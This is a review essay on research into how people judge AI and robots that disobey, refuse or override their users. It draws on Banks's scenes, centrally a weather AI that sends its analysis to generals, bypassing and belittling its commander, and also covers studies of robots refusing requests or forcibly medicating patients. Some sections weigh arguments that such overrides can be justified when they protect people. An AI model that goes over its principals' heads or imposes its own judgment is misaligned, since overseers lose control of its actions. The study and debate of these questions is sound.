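The betrayal scene is missing because so few people condemned the AI that Banks did not sort their complaints into themes. That AI had answered its user's question satisfactorily. So little condemnation is what one would expect if people mostly judge an AI by whether it does its job and gets along with them.

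Banks proposes that people could judge an AI to be behaving badly in a particular situation based on non-performance and discordance together. Non-performance is a functional fault and discordance a social one, so on this account an AI's badness lies somewhere between a malfunction and a moral wrong. She connects the idea with the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's 1994 work on the "scripts" of technical objects, which are the assumptions designers build into an object about who will use it and what each party will do. A vending machine's script is that a person puts in money and receives a snack. If the machine took the money and gave a warning about sugar instead of the snack, it would depart from its script, and the customer might well feel disobeyed as well as cheated.

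Banks describes an AI's script as roughly that of a helpful, low-risk tool that is generally obedient and moderately friendly. This would explain how the weather AI could finish its analysis and still fail. Its script was to produce the analysis, give it to the user and defer to the user about what happened next, but the AI followed only part of that script.

People seem to hold an AI to this script more strictly than they would a human assistant. They expect human assistants to have bad days, disagree with them and slack off occasionally. Banks suggests that people expect an AI to always perform and be agreeable, and that they see a lapse as bad behaviour. People can object even when the software works as its designers intended. P20, an educator, complained about constantly having to get Microsoft's Copilot "out of my grill" because it appeared in unwanted places.

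The framework is tentative because the sample was small, there was only one coder and, as Banks says, researchers must still break it into parts and test it on other populations and with other ways of representing each moral violation. Her choice of scenes also makes non-performance easy to find, because she wrote the AI as failing to give users what they wanted in the harm, degradation, oppression and dishonesty scenes. The weather scene is better evidence, because people complained even though the AI had done the analysis.

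The two categories are also very broad. Non-performance includes poor answers, refusals and doing something other than what the user requested, while discordance includes almost any failure of manners. Almost any bad behaviour by an AI seems to fit at least one of them, so the framework doesn't predict much. It would be more informative if it ranked the two faults, for example by predicting whether people would condemn a courteous AI that ignored its instructions more than a rude one that followed them.

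### Machines that have permission to decide

If people object to machines taking certain roles, they should still object when someone has given a machine that role. The best evidence on this comes from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), in which the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of decisions about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. They recruited online workers from the United States and Canada. Studies that compared two groups usually had about 240 participants.

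In most of the studies, each participant read about a decision by either a human or a computer. In the surgery story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. His parents can't be reached, so either Dr. Jones or HealthComp, "an autonomous statistics-based computer system", decides whether to operate. Participants rated whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether somebody should forbid it from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

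| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike | The terrorist survives and four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike | Success or failure, results combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Surgery | The child recovers completely | 3.43 | 2.71 |

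People rated the machine lower every time, even when the surgery succeeded, so they were not just assuming that a computer would make a worse choice. In the study that compared successful and failed drone strikes, success raised the average rating by about 0.7 points, but the computer was rated about 1.6 points below the colonel, and that gap did not differ reliably between the two outcomes. People would probably still have thought poorly of the weather AI if its forecast had been perfect.

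These results separate the second view from the first, because HealthComp did not take the decision from anyone. Permission did not make people comfortable with a computer deciding whether to operate on a child, though it may be enough to excuse an assistant that books a taxi. The ratings don't show whom people were criticising. Someone who says that a hospital computer should not make the decision may be objecting to the hospital, and none of the three questions covered whether the computer had acted wrongly.

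Bigman and Gray explain the aversion by how people perceive minds. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. Participants thought the computers had less of both than humans, especially experience. In the parole study, they rated the human committee's experience at 3.70 out of 5 and the computer's at 1.20. For agency, the ratings were 3.88 for the committee and 2.73 for the computer.

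A mediation analysis then tested whether these perceptions could account for the gap in permissibility between the human and the machine, by estimating the gap again with perceived agency and experience held constant. For parole, the estimated effect of having a machine decide shrank from −0.80 to −0.32. For the failed surgery, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with people objecting to machine decisions because they think machines lack a full mind. But participants rated mind and permissibility in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't rule out that people who disliked the decision rated the machine lower on everything.

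Bigman and Gray therefore tried to make the machine seem more capable of feeling. HealthComp either described itself as devoid of emotion in an expressionless voice or claimed to have feelings in an expressive one. The second version raised its perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility rating hardly moved, from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce. They suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people and that this cancelled out any gain. Banks's participants reacted similarly to the AI that talked about bad days. A more human manner may make a machine seem both more qualified to decide and more of an impostor.

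When 100 participants could choose who should decide about the surgery, four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from HealthComp. The weather AI began in this advisory role, since the commander had asked it for an analysis and a recommendation. Once it declared the commander's approval unimportant, it could no longer be defended as just an adviser. But it did not order the advance, so people who saw it as usurping a military decision somewhat overstated what it did.

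People will also let a machine decide if they can see that it decides much better. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. This is a serious problem for the claim that some roles never belong to a machine, because an advantage of 20 percentage points was enough for most participants to choose one. But the advantage had to be obvious. When participants rated only one decision-maker, learning that its success rate was 95% instead of 75% made no reliable difference, even though the text also gave the average for doctors. The weather AI claimed to be superior, but nothing in Banks's account suggests that participants saw a track record or any other evidence for it.

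Bigman and Gray point out that they tested only decisions with serious moral consequences, so they can't say whether people feel the same about ordinary ones. Their participants were also judging decisions that didn't affect them or their families. Most people in 2018 had never had a long conversation with a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since.

### Independence comes last on the list

In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked 376 US adults to rate how important various qualities are for an AI to function well, on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents rated two items for each of six themes. Agency averaged 3.55, while the other five themes (performance, adaptability, social good, ethics and responsibility, and good relations with users) averaged between 6.73 and 7.46.

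Lau and colleagues define "agency" as the capacity to set, plan and achieve goals independently, within limits of safety and context. Bigman and Gray use the term for something more basic, whether people see a machine as able to think and plan at all. The two results are compatible because people may trust a machine's decisions more if they believe it can think, and still not want it to choose its own goals. For example, a commander would probably like an AI to understand the campaign but would not want it to form its own views about who should run it.

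The low rating supports Banks's suggestion that people want a helpful tool, but it is weaker evidence of disapproval than it looks. Respondents rated importance, and a person can consider a quality unimportant, like a sunroof in a car, without minding it. Lau and colleagues suggest that respondents were reluctant to endorse highly self-directed or sentient AI, but the ratings don't show why respondents gave them. Answers also varied more for agency than for any other theme, so some people evidently valued it.

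Lau and colleagues derived the themes by asking 11 language models what it means for an AI to function well and sorting the answers into categories. Agency accounted for only nine of 547 coded passages, and they kept it mainly because it is important in debates about AI. Members of the public might have produced a different list. Lau and colleagues also stress that the themes are abstract statements about an ideal AI, which may not match how people respond to an AI that has just acted independently on their behalf.

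### Would a politer AI have escaped condemnation?

The weather AI's boast could by itself explain much of the reaction, since Banks lists complaints from 20 people, 16 of whom complained of aggression or trespass. Researchers studying how robots should refuse improper requests have varied a machine's tone while keeping its decision the same.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot objects with either a tactful question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and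 objection and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

The study draws on politeness theory, in which "face" is the public self-image that people want to protect. Any refusal on moral grounds threatens the face of the person who made the request, and a rebuke threatens it more than a tactful question does. Jackson and colleagues expected people to prefer a response whose harshness matched the seriousness of the request.

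People found the rebuke far too harsh for a student who only wanted a hint. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 89,000 in favour of this conclusion. For the wallet, the evidence weakly favoured the rebuke being about right and the question being too mild, with Bayes factors below 3. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint (a Bayes factor of 96), not when it spoke harshly about the wallet.

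The robot's tone had no meaningful effect on how serious people considered the request or how permissible they thought it would have been for the robot to comply. Both ratings depended on the request itself. For permissibility, an explanation based on the request alone fitted the data about five times better than the next best one. People could apparently dislike the robot's manner without changing their minds about what it should do. But Jackson and colleagues asked whether it would be acceptable for the robot to obey, not whether it was wrong to refuse, so they did not directly measure how tone affects judgements of an override.

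Bluntness isn't necessarily a fault in a machine. In an experiment reported in *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), 31 people from a university community made improper requests to a robot teammate, ranging from a harmless prank to tampering with a colleague's pay. The robot answered in one of four ways: a flat condemnation, a formal apology with an appeal to the team's rules, chummy sarcasm, or a vague expression of surprise. Participants judged the direct, formal strategies more effective and more appropriate than the indirect, informal ones. A robot that calls a colleague "friend" while hinting that they are doing something wrong claims a familiarity it doesn't have, which is close to what Banks calls trespass.

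Mott and colleagues also note that robots may lack the standing to criticise people. Earlier research had found that people expect more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and many may want the robot to leave any rebuking to the humans present. Participants who watched Jackson and colleagues' videos saw the student as ranking only slightly above the robot. A commander outranks an AI by much more, so a harsh tone might hurt people's opinion of the weather AI more than it hurt their opinion of Pepper.

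Tone can't fully explain why people object to what machines do. Most of the computers in Bigman and Gray's studies were silent, and people still rated them as less acceptable decision-makers than humans. A machine's manners seem to affect how much people like it and whether they find its reply fitting, but people can object to its role even when it isn't rude.

These experiments leave out the most distinctive part of the weather AI's message, its claim about who is in charge. Pepper tells the student that the request is wrong, whereas the weather AI tells the commander that his or her approval does not matter. A courteous AI could make the same claim ("With great respect, I don't need the commander's approval"), and an abrupt one could leave it out ("Storm coming. Headquarters informed"). Comparing people's judgments of those two messages would show whether they object more to rudeness or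 to an AI claiming that authority.

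## Third view: an override can be right when it protects people

Five of the 28 people Banks interviewed had mixed views of the AI that bypassed its user to send a weather analysis. They generally thought it was concerned with safety, and that acting on its own was probably right even though it broke protocol. People who take this view can accept much of the first two views, including that nobody authorised the AI and that it made a poor assistant, but still think that needless deaths would have been worse. Similarly, most car owners would thank a passer-by who smashed their window without asking to free a child on a hot day.

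P05, a caregiver, said that "he was trying to do that for the safety of the team members", although the AI's stated reason was that its analysis was superior. P05 does not appear in any of the lists of complaints about the scene. This is consistent with a mixed verdict, but Banks does not say which five people gave one.

Participants supplied this motive themselves, so the interviews suggest that motive matters but can't show how much. Some participants may have already felt lenient towards the AI and then looked for a good reason for what it did.

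People don't always judge an AI less harshly because it meant to help. The AI in the oppression scene was trying to help a worker meet a deadline, yet most participants condemned it. A missed deadline is less serious than a military disaster, and this AI also made threats, but the worker's protests against the help may matter more. Experiments with robots in warehouses and hospitals provide better evidence on this.

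### Refusing a dangerous request

This view is easiest to defend when a person asks a machine to do something plainly dangerous. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) present a simulated environment for training robots to decide when to refuse an instruction. To make the simulated people react realistically, they first asked 54 real people to rate robots in ten short scenes. In one scene, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above the robot's rated capacity.

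Each scene had three versions. The robot either lifted the crate, refused and expressed concern that someone could get hurt, or refused and offered to fetch a dolly. Participants read all ten scenes, with one of the three responses chosen at random for each, and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

In these scenes, participants' trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. Participants thought the robot that offered an alternative was the safest and the one that expressed concern was the most empathetic, but they trusted the two about equally.

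The large gap is less surprising given that all ten requests were clearly risky. A robot that refused every request would have been rated very highly in this study. The ratings therefore don't measure how people react when an overcautious robot refuses a safe request, which is probably the more common annoyance. Participants also never saw a curt refusal that expressed no concern and offered no alternative. Most of them lived in Ukraine, their mean age was 22, and about 41% had some experience with robotics. The trust scores that Kuzmenko and Shvai report for their trained robots add no evidence about the public, because they come from simulated people whose reactions were fitted to the same 54 participants.

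The supervisor in the crate scene also loses very little. The crate stays on the floor, and the supervisor can unpack it, find a stronger machine or lift it by hand. A robot that refuses to help usually leaves the other person free to try something else.

### Forcing medication on a patient

In a harder case, a nurse has to override either a doctor or a patient. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, uses a story set in 2035 in which a doctor tells a nurse to make sure that a patient takes their medication, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The patient refuses. The nurse, who is either a human or an advanced robot, then obeys the doctor and medicates the patient by force, or accepts the refusal and leaves the patient alone.

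In the first of four experiments, 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, each read one version. They rated their agreement with ten statements, such as that the nurse's actions were necessary, morally right or inhumane, and Laakasuo and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Participants generally preferred a nurse who disobeyed the doctor and respected the patient's wishes. They rated the robot and the human about equally for this choice, but rated the robot almost a point lower than the human for using force.

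The next two experiments varied something else as well, and the robot did worse than the human for using force in every condition.

| Participants | Version of the story | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors, Espoo | Basic version | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | The nurse has a record of good work | 0.58 |
| 981 people online | The nurse has a record of mistakes | 0.68 |
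| 267 library visitors, Helsinki | The patient's health is unchanged the next day | 0.56 |
| 267 library visitors, Helsinki | The patient dies of a sudden illness the next day | 0.70 |

In the fourth experiment, with 500 people online, either a human or an AI doctor gave the order. Participants again thought worse of the robot nurse than of the human nurse for using force, whichever doctor had ordered it. They approved most of a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor.

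These experiments partly support the third view, because participants did not judge the robot more harshly than the human for disobeying a doctor. One might have expected otherwise from Bigman and Gray's work on people's dislike of machines making moral decisions. People preferred a human nurse with a record of mistakes to follow the order and use force, by 0.35 points, but they showed no such preference for an error-prone robot, apparently because they did not want an unreliable robot to hold a patient down.

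The disobedient nurse, however, protects the patient's choice rather than their health. The doctor gave the order because the patient might be in danger, so in the doctor's view the nurse who uses force is keeping the patient safe. People who think an AI may break the rules to protect someone therefore need to say what it is protecting them from. The participants seem to have cared more about protecting the patient from the nurse's use of force than from the illness.

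The story made that choice easier. In it, the medication isn't absolutely necessary, according to the nurse's experience or information, and Laakasuo and colleagues wanted readers to understand that the patient could recover without it. Someone could object to force here and still want a nurse to give insulin to a delirious diabetic. Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Vanderelst and Willems that people's ratings of a care robot varied with how ill the patient was and whether the robot repeated a request or used force.

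*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023), a later paper by the lead researcher alone, summarizes the results as showing that people allow humans, but not machines, to decide on forced medication. This is stronger than the ratings justify. The ratings are averages on a scale, and they show that participants tolerated force less from a robot than from a human, but not that they permitted the human to use it.

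Interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, suggest why people might judge a robot more harshly than a human. An anthropologist on Laakasuo and colleagues' team read them the version in which a robot uses force. Most reacted with fear or aversion, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened. Many were so concerned about this that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought that would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. But many said a human could at least explain herself or show sympathy.

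A 91-year-old woman said she would accept a decision made "for my benefit", but would be on edge if she noticed that "the robot only thinks about itself". Like P05, she cared about the machine's purpose. She also worried that a patient might be unable to tell whether the doctor had really ordered the treatment.

### Insisting without force

In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) removed both the doctor's order and the physical force from the scenario. Their 524 participants, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, read about Lena, either a nurse or a nursing robot, who cares for a woman at home. The woman has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then says either that she respects the woman's decision or that she doesn't accept it and the woman will have to take the medicine.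 The story ends before readers learn whether the woman gives in.

The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, with the human and the robot combined.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena overrides the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the refusal, and they thought her much warmer when she did. But they considered her slightly more competent and trustworthy when she insisted. They trusted her more for insisting only when she had talked about the benefits of the medicine (5.54 against 5.01). When she had talked about the harm of not taking it, they trusted her about equally whether or not she insisted.

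In both studies, participants put more trust in the agent that guarded against physical harm, although the difference was over three points for the overloaded crate and only about a quarter of a point for the medicine. But in the medicine story, moral acceptance was higher for the agent that let the patient decide, even at some risk to her health.

The 16 items used to measure acceptance include whether Lena is nice and whether she is sympathetic, so some of the gap may reflect her brusque way of telling the patient to take the medicine rather than moral disapproval. Even when she insisted, her average score of 4.54 was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not condemn her outright.

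The robot's acceptance ratings were no lower than the human's, and overriding the patient reduced acceptance by a similar amount for both. Soares and colleagues had expected the robot to get lower ratings, as it had when it used force in the Finnish experiments. One explanation is that people mind a machine's physical force more than its insistence. Another is that the robot gave its reasons, which the care home residents had thought only a human nurse could do. Lena gave a reason in every version of the story, so the results fit either explanation. The samples also differed in nationality and recruitment. Soares and colleagues recruited the Portuguese and Brazilian participants through acquaintances and social networks, and most were women with a university education.

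### Declining to do harm and imposing a benefit

People seem to judge a machine that refuses to do harm differently from one that imposes a benefit on someone who objects. They trusted the robot that wouldn't lift a dangerous load, and they accepted a robot nurse's refusal to medicate a patient by force as readily as a human's. They were less accepting when the machine forced the patient to take the medicine. If this distinction is right, protecting people gives an AI a good reason to refuse an instruction but a weaker one to override someone's decision about their own life.

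None of these researchers tested the distinction directly. The crate study includes no imposed benefits, and its dangers are obvious, whereas the need for the medicine is doubtful. Readers might have weighed the risks in each story without applying any principle about imposing things on people.

The Finnish experiments come closest to a fair test because participants judged both choices in the same situation. But the nurse who imposed the medicine also used force and followed an order, and participants could have disliked either of these. The Portuguese and Brazilian results help a little, since acceptance fell even without force or a doctor's order. A more convincing experiment would describe a patient with a fatal illness that has a cheap cure, then compare a robot that forces the cure on the patient with one that refuses to help the patient throw it away. If people objected only to the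 first robot, the distinction between forcing and refusing to help would have much stronger support.

A machine can also impose a benefit by refusing an instruction. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The robot does nothing to him, but it has still decided what is good for him. It therefore seems to matter whose safety is at stake as well as whether the machine acts. Unlike a robot that refuses to harm others by driving into a crowd, this one overrules an adult about his own body.

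The weather AI told other people about the analysis so that they could stop the commander from risking soldiers' lives. It doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it neither refused the commander's request nor forced anything on the soldiers it might have saved. The commander probably objected, but most of the danger fell on people who had no say. Many people would admire a nurse who, in a similar position, reported a reckless surgeon to the hospital. None of the experiments on refusals and medication included a machine that reports a danger to someone else, so they can't show whether people would admire it too.

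Some evidence suggests that people's approval depends on whom the machine protects. Laakasuo describes an experiment about a rescue at sea in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers one innocent person. Participants thought it was wrong for a robot to save the two drunk people instead of the innocent one, but they did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for one choice than for the other. If this applies to other cases, people may hold a protective AI to a stricter standard than a human who makes the same choice.

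A machine's appearance can also matter. In Laakasuo's experiment, 624 people judged agents in dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save others. They condemned more strongly the decision to sacrifice someone when a photograph showed a robot that people find creepy than when it showed a human or a pleasant-looking robot. The interaction between appearance and decision was modestly significant (p = 0.03), and the effect did not appear in a second study that used symbolic faces instead of photographs.

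### When a well-meant override ends badly

Suppose the generals call off the advance because of the AI's message, but the storm never arrives and the enemy uses the delay to attack. The AI may have meant well, but its message led to a disaster. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared people's reactions to the same events when a human was responsible and when a machine was. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

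If that is right, good intentions would protect an AI from blame less than they would protect a person. Many people would forgive a captain who sent the same warning and was wrong, if she said she was trying to save lives. The AI might also gain more than she would from being right, since people who cared mainly about the result could overlook its boast once the storm had arrived.

One of the Finnish experiments offers a partial test, because some participants read that the patient died the day after the nurse's decision. The story mentioned only a sudden bout of sickness and did not blame the nurse, but the death still lowered participants' ratings of what the nurse had done. When the nurse had used force, ratings fell by 0.60 points for the robot and 0.46 for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Bigman and Gray's drone experiment, success likewise did not reliably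 narrow the gap between the colonel and the computer.

Neither result supports or refutes the idea that outcomes matter more for machines. The Finnish experiment divided 267 people into eight groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Because Laakasuo and colleagues deliberately left out the nurse's motives, the experiment also can't show whether a good motive excuses a human more than a machine.

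P05 and the 91-year-old care home resident both talked about what a machine was trying to do, so people don't always ignore a machine's apparent intentions. But Hidalgo and colleagues describe a tendency, which a few interview remarks can't disprove. An experiment could test it with eight versions of the weather scene, varying whether an officer or an AI sends the message, whether the sender is concerned for the soldiers or for its own reputation, and whether the storm arrives. If Hidalgo and colleagues are right, changing the motive should affect people's opinion of the officer more, and changing the weather should affect their opinion of the AI more.

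### Giving reasons and letting the user overrule them

Some engineers argue that machines should be able to disobey. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that a person can give a dangerous instruction by mistake, out of malice, or because they don't understand the situation. A machine that always obeys will carry out all of these. But machines make mistakes too, so Slavkovik and colleagues think a refusal is responsible only if the machine can justify it, and that people should have the last word in at least some situations.

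They propose that a machine consider in turn whether an instruction is possible, safe, consistent with law and ethics, and efficient. If it refuses, it gives its reasons, which the user may challenge. To overrule the machine, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for what happens. When the objection is legal or ethical, they also have to discuss it with the machine. The machine shouldn't question every instruction, because that would make it too slow to be useful.

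Whether the user can overrule a refusal depends on the reason for it.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | There is no food in the house to make a sandwich |
| It endangers the user | Yes | A guide robot won't cross because a driver is running a red light |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No | An industrial robot protects workers nearby |
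| It endangers the machine | In an emergency | Driving off-road would damage a robot taxi |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A passenger wants the taxi to make an illegal U-turn |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Another cleaning robot is already due to mop the floor |

The main principle is that people may accept risks for themselves but not for others. An industrial robot's operator can't consent to a danger on behalf of the workers near it. This fits the medication studies, in which participants preferred to let patients make decisions that might harm only themselves.

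Slavkovik and colleagues don't apply the principle consistently, however. They say that a user should be able to overrule a refusal meant for the user's own safety, but elsewhere that the owner of the guide robot should have no choice. Perhaps the difference is that people can accept only risks they know about, and the owner, who is blind, has not seen the car. That would be a sensible exception, and it would give the robot a reason to describe the danger before letting anyone overrule it.

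A refusal to send phishing emails is harder for Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal to handle. They classify it as an ethical objection, which the user can overrule by accepting liability. But the people who receive the emails haven't consented to being defrauded, just as the factory workers haven't consented to being hit by a robot. It's hard to see why a user should be able to accept the risk for one group and not the other. They reason that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person who knowingly breaks a rule and takes responsibility for it should be able to require the machine's help. Someone who thinks an AI should protect third parties has no reason to accept that reasoning.

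Under this proposal, the weather AI could refuse to help with an advance that it thought would endanger the soldiers. It would have to show the commander how its analysis pointed to that danger, and a claim to be superior would not be enough. The commander could not overrule it simply by offering to take the blame, because the soldiers would bear the risk. But Slavkovik and colleagues discuss only refusals of explicit instructions, so their argument would allow the AI to stop helping the commander but would not by itself justify writing to the generals.

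We don't know whether the public would want the power to overrule a machine's objections, because no participant in these experiments read about a person who tried to. In the crate study, for example, the story ends when the robot refuses. Participants might have trusted it less if it had lifted the crate as soon as the supervisor accepted responsibility, or they might have been annoyed if it had kept refusing.

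## Fourth view: the fault lies with people, because a machine cannot be insubordinate

Before showing participants the weather scene, Banks asked them how AI can be bad, and 17 of the 28 talked about bad ways in which people use it. Some added that this was not the AI's fault, and P23 said, "That's a people problem." Somebody who sees the weather scene the same way will hold the people behind the AI responsible: the engineer who built a system that could write to headquarters without asking, the officer who decided to use it, and the commander who never said who should see the result. They will not call the AI insubordinate, just as they would not call a lorry insubordinate for rolling down a hill because its driver forgot the handbrake.

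This view holds that the fault lies with the people who use the AI or those who develop it. It also holds that a machine can't be insubordinate, because only somebody who owes obedience to a superior can be. A person can accept either claim without the other. Parents who blame themselves for a child's disobedience still think that the child disobeyed. Someone who sees an AI as a mere mechanism might attribute its behaviour to bad luck and blame nobody.

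### Blaming the user or the programmer

In all seven scenes, some participants criticised the user. They mostly thought the user should have understood what the AI could and couldn't do. P10 found it strange that anyone would keep arguing with something that thinks faster than they do, since "you can always just walk away". P24 would have switched to another model. Participants who knew the technology well often blamed poor prompting, and P13 said the user "did not give clear parameters". Some participants thought the AI had behaved badly but found the exchange funny because the user had been so foolish.

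Others blamed the programmer. P23 said that an untruthful AI was "looking out for its best interests" and that this must have come from whoever programmed it. P22 thought the worst parts of ChatGPT were "the humans behind it". People who had never used these systems also blamed the humans involved. P28 spread the responsibility more widely and stayed neutral about the betrayal scene, reasoning that an AI will promote whatever the society around it promotes.

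Banks doesn't say how many participants blamed a human in each scene, so her paper doesn't show how common this was for the weather AI. She says participants implicated the user and programmer least in the scene where the AI recommends a chaotic essay, which is also the scene they condemned most. This would be expected if blaming the AI leaves less blame for people. But the user in that scene had only asked for help with structure, which left little to criticise.

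The complaints about users don't fit the weather scene well. Walking away won't get the analysis back from the generals. A clearer prompt might have helped, but few people would think to forbid something they had never known an AI to do. That complaint is fairer in the betrayal scene, where the AI's behaviour is familiar.

The case against the developer is stronger, since developers can decide whether an AI may send a message without approval. But a language model learns its behaviour from text and feedback, and its developers may never have written a rule about bypassing a commander, or even imagined the situation. They might be guilty of carelessness, which is a different fault from deciding to bypass the commander.

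### A bond that a machine lacks

*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) gives a more detailed version of the argument that machines can't be insubordinate. It distinguishes two kinds of wrong. Some acts are wrong because of what they cause, whoever does them. A broken arm is just as bad whether a nurse or a machine causes it. Other acts are wrong because they break an obligation that one party has to another. Ignoring a boss's instructions is wrong for an employee but not for a passer-by.

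Maninger and Shank place harm, unfairness and degradation in the first group, and betrayal, subversion and oppression in the second. Those in the second group depend on social ties that machines seldom have. People don't expect loyalty from a laptop, for example. Maninger and Shank therefore expected people to judge an AI differently from a human mainly when it betrayed, subverted or oppressed someone.

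To test this, Maninger and Shank used short scenes that Scott Clifford and colleagues had published in 2015, each describing a person who violates one moral foundation. Clifford's team had kept a scene only if at least 60% of readers matched it to the intended foundation. Maninger and Shank rewrote 18 of the scenes, three for each foundation, so that a robot, program or smart device committed the violation. In their first study, 135 online workers each rated six of the AI scenes. Maninger and Shank then compared the answers with those that Clifford's team had collected about humans several years earlier.

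The second study was a fairer comparison. Maninger and Shank turned their AI scenes back into human ones, keeping their other changes, and randomly assigned 281 new participants to read about either humans or AIs. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was and how much they blamed the human or AI. They also chose which moral norm the behaviour violated, or said it wasn't morally wrong.

One of the three authority scenes lost its authority figure in this process. In Clifford's original, a girl keeps interrupting her teacher. In the AI version, a smart home device keeps interrupting someone who is telling a story. When Maninger and Shank replaced the device with a human, the scene became one person interrupting another. Participants saw no moral violation in it, so Maninger and Shank left it out of their analysis.

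That left two scenes about authority. In one, a robot turns its back and moves away while its user questions its work. In the other, a smart home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service. The table shows how participants classified these scenes and their human versions.

| What participants thought it violated | Study 1: AI | Study 1: human | Study 2: AI | Study 2: human |
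|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 18.9% | 71.3% | 20.7% | 56.4% |
| Another moral norm | 37.8% | 8.9% | 40.2% | 25.5% |
| Nothing, not morally wrong | 43.3% | 19.8% | 39.1% | 18.1% |

About 60% of participants thought the AI had done something wrong, but only a fifth thought it had defied authority. In the second study, among those who saw some moral wrong, about 34% classified the AI's behaviour as a violation of authority, compared with 69% for the human's. The difference between the AI and human versions is therefore not only due to people taking the AI's behaviour less seriously.

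Participants also recognised oppression less often in an AI (34.4%) than in a human (52.7%) in the second study, though the difference in the first study was less reliable. Contrary to the prediction, they identified betrayal about as often in an AI (44.1%) as in a human (49.0%) once Maninger and Shank had matched the scenes closely. Two of the three predictions made from social bonds therefore held.

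The authority result has a weakness, because Maninger and Shank changed who was ignored as well as who did the ignoring. The human in the second study ignores a boss, whereas the robot ignores a user. A user is more like a customer, and a shop assistant who walks away from a customer is rude but not insubordinate. More participants might have chosen authority if the robot had ignored a supervisor.

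A defender of the fourth view could reply that this supports the view, because a machine has a user where a person would have a boss. But that reply is weaker for the weather AI, which Banks placed in what looks like a military hierarchy. A loud television also matters much less than an army's advance. The two scenes show that people don't automatically treat an AI's user as its superior, but they can't show what people think when an AI does have one.

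### Almost as immoral as a human

People's judgments of AIs and humans differed much less when they rated wrongness than when they chose a category. On a five-point scale, Maninger and Shank's participants rated the authority scenes 2.66 on average for an AI and 3.11 for a human in the second study, and the gap was almost the same in the first.

A Chinese experiment found an even smaller difference. For *Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics* (2024), He, Gu and colleagues showed 40 students at Shenzhen University short scenes in which either "an AI" or "somebody" betrayed a group, defied an authority or did something odd but harmless, such as wearing a heavy coat on a hot afternoon. The students rated each act from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral).

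The students' average rating for subversion was 1.78 for an AI and 1.68 for a human. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.013) but only a tenth of a point, and the students evidently thought that both had behaved immorally. There also seems to be a misprint, because He and colleagues give 1.778 both as the average for an AI and as the average for AIs and humans together, which is impossible if humans scored 1.675. If 1.778 is the combined average, the AI's score was about 1.88 and the gap was 0.2, which is still small.

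The students wore scalp electrodes while they read. He and colleagues measured an early dip in brain activity, called the N1, that researchers associate with automatic processing before deliberate thought. The dip was larger when a human defied authority than when an AI did (5.1 against 3.8 microvolts), and there was no such difference for the harmless scenes. He and colleagues conclude that an AI's subversion provokes a weaker moral intuition. That may be right, but an automatic response can also reflect attention, and the students may have found a defiant person more interesting than a defiant AI.

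He and colleagues also found that students who cared more about authority in daily life judged disobedient humans more harshly, but their attitude to authority didn't predict how they judged disobedient AIs. He and colleagues suggest that most people have never encountered an AI with a low rank in an organisation such as an army, so they don't know how to apply their views about authority to one. This gives some reason to doubt that a more conservative group of interviewees would have condemned Banks's weather AI more often, but not a strong one, because a study of only 40 students could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

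### Much less blame

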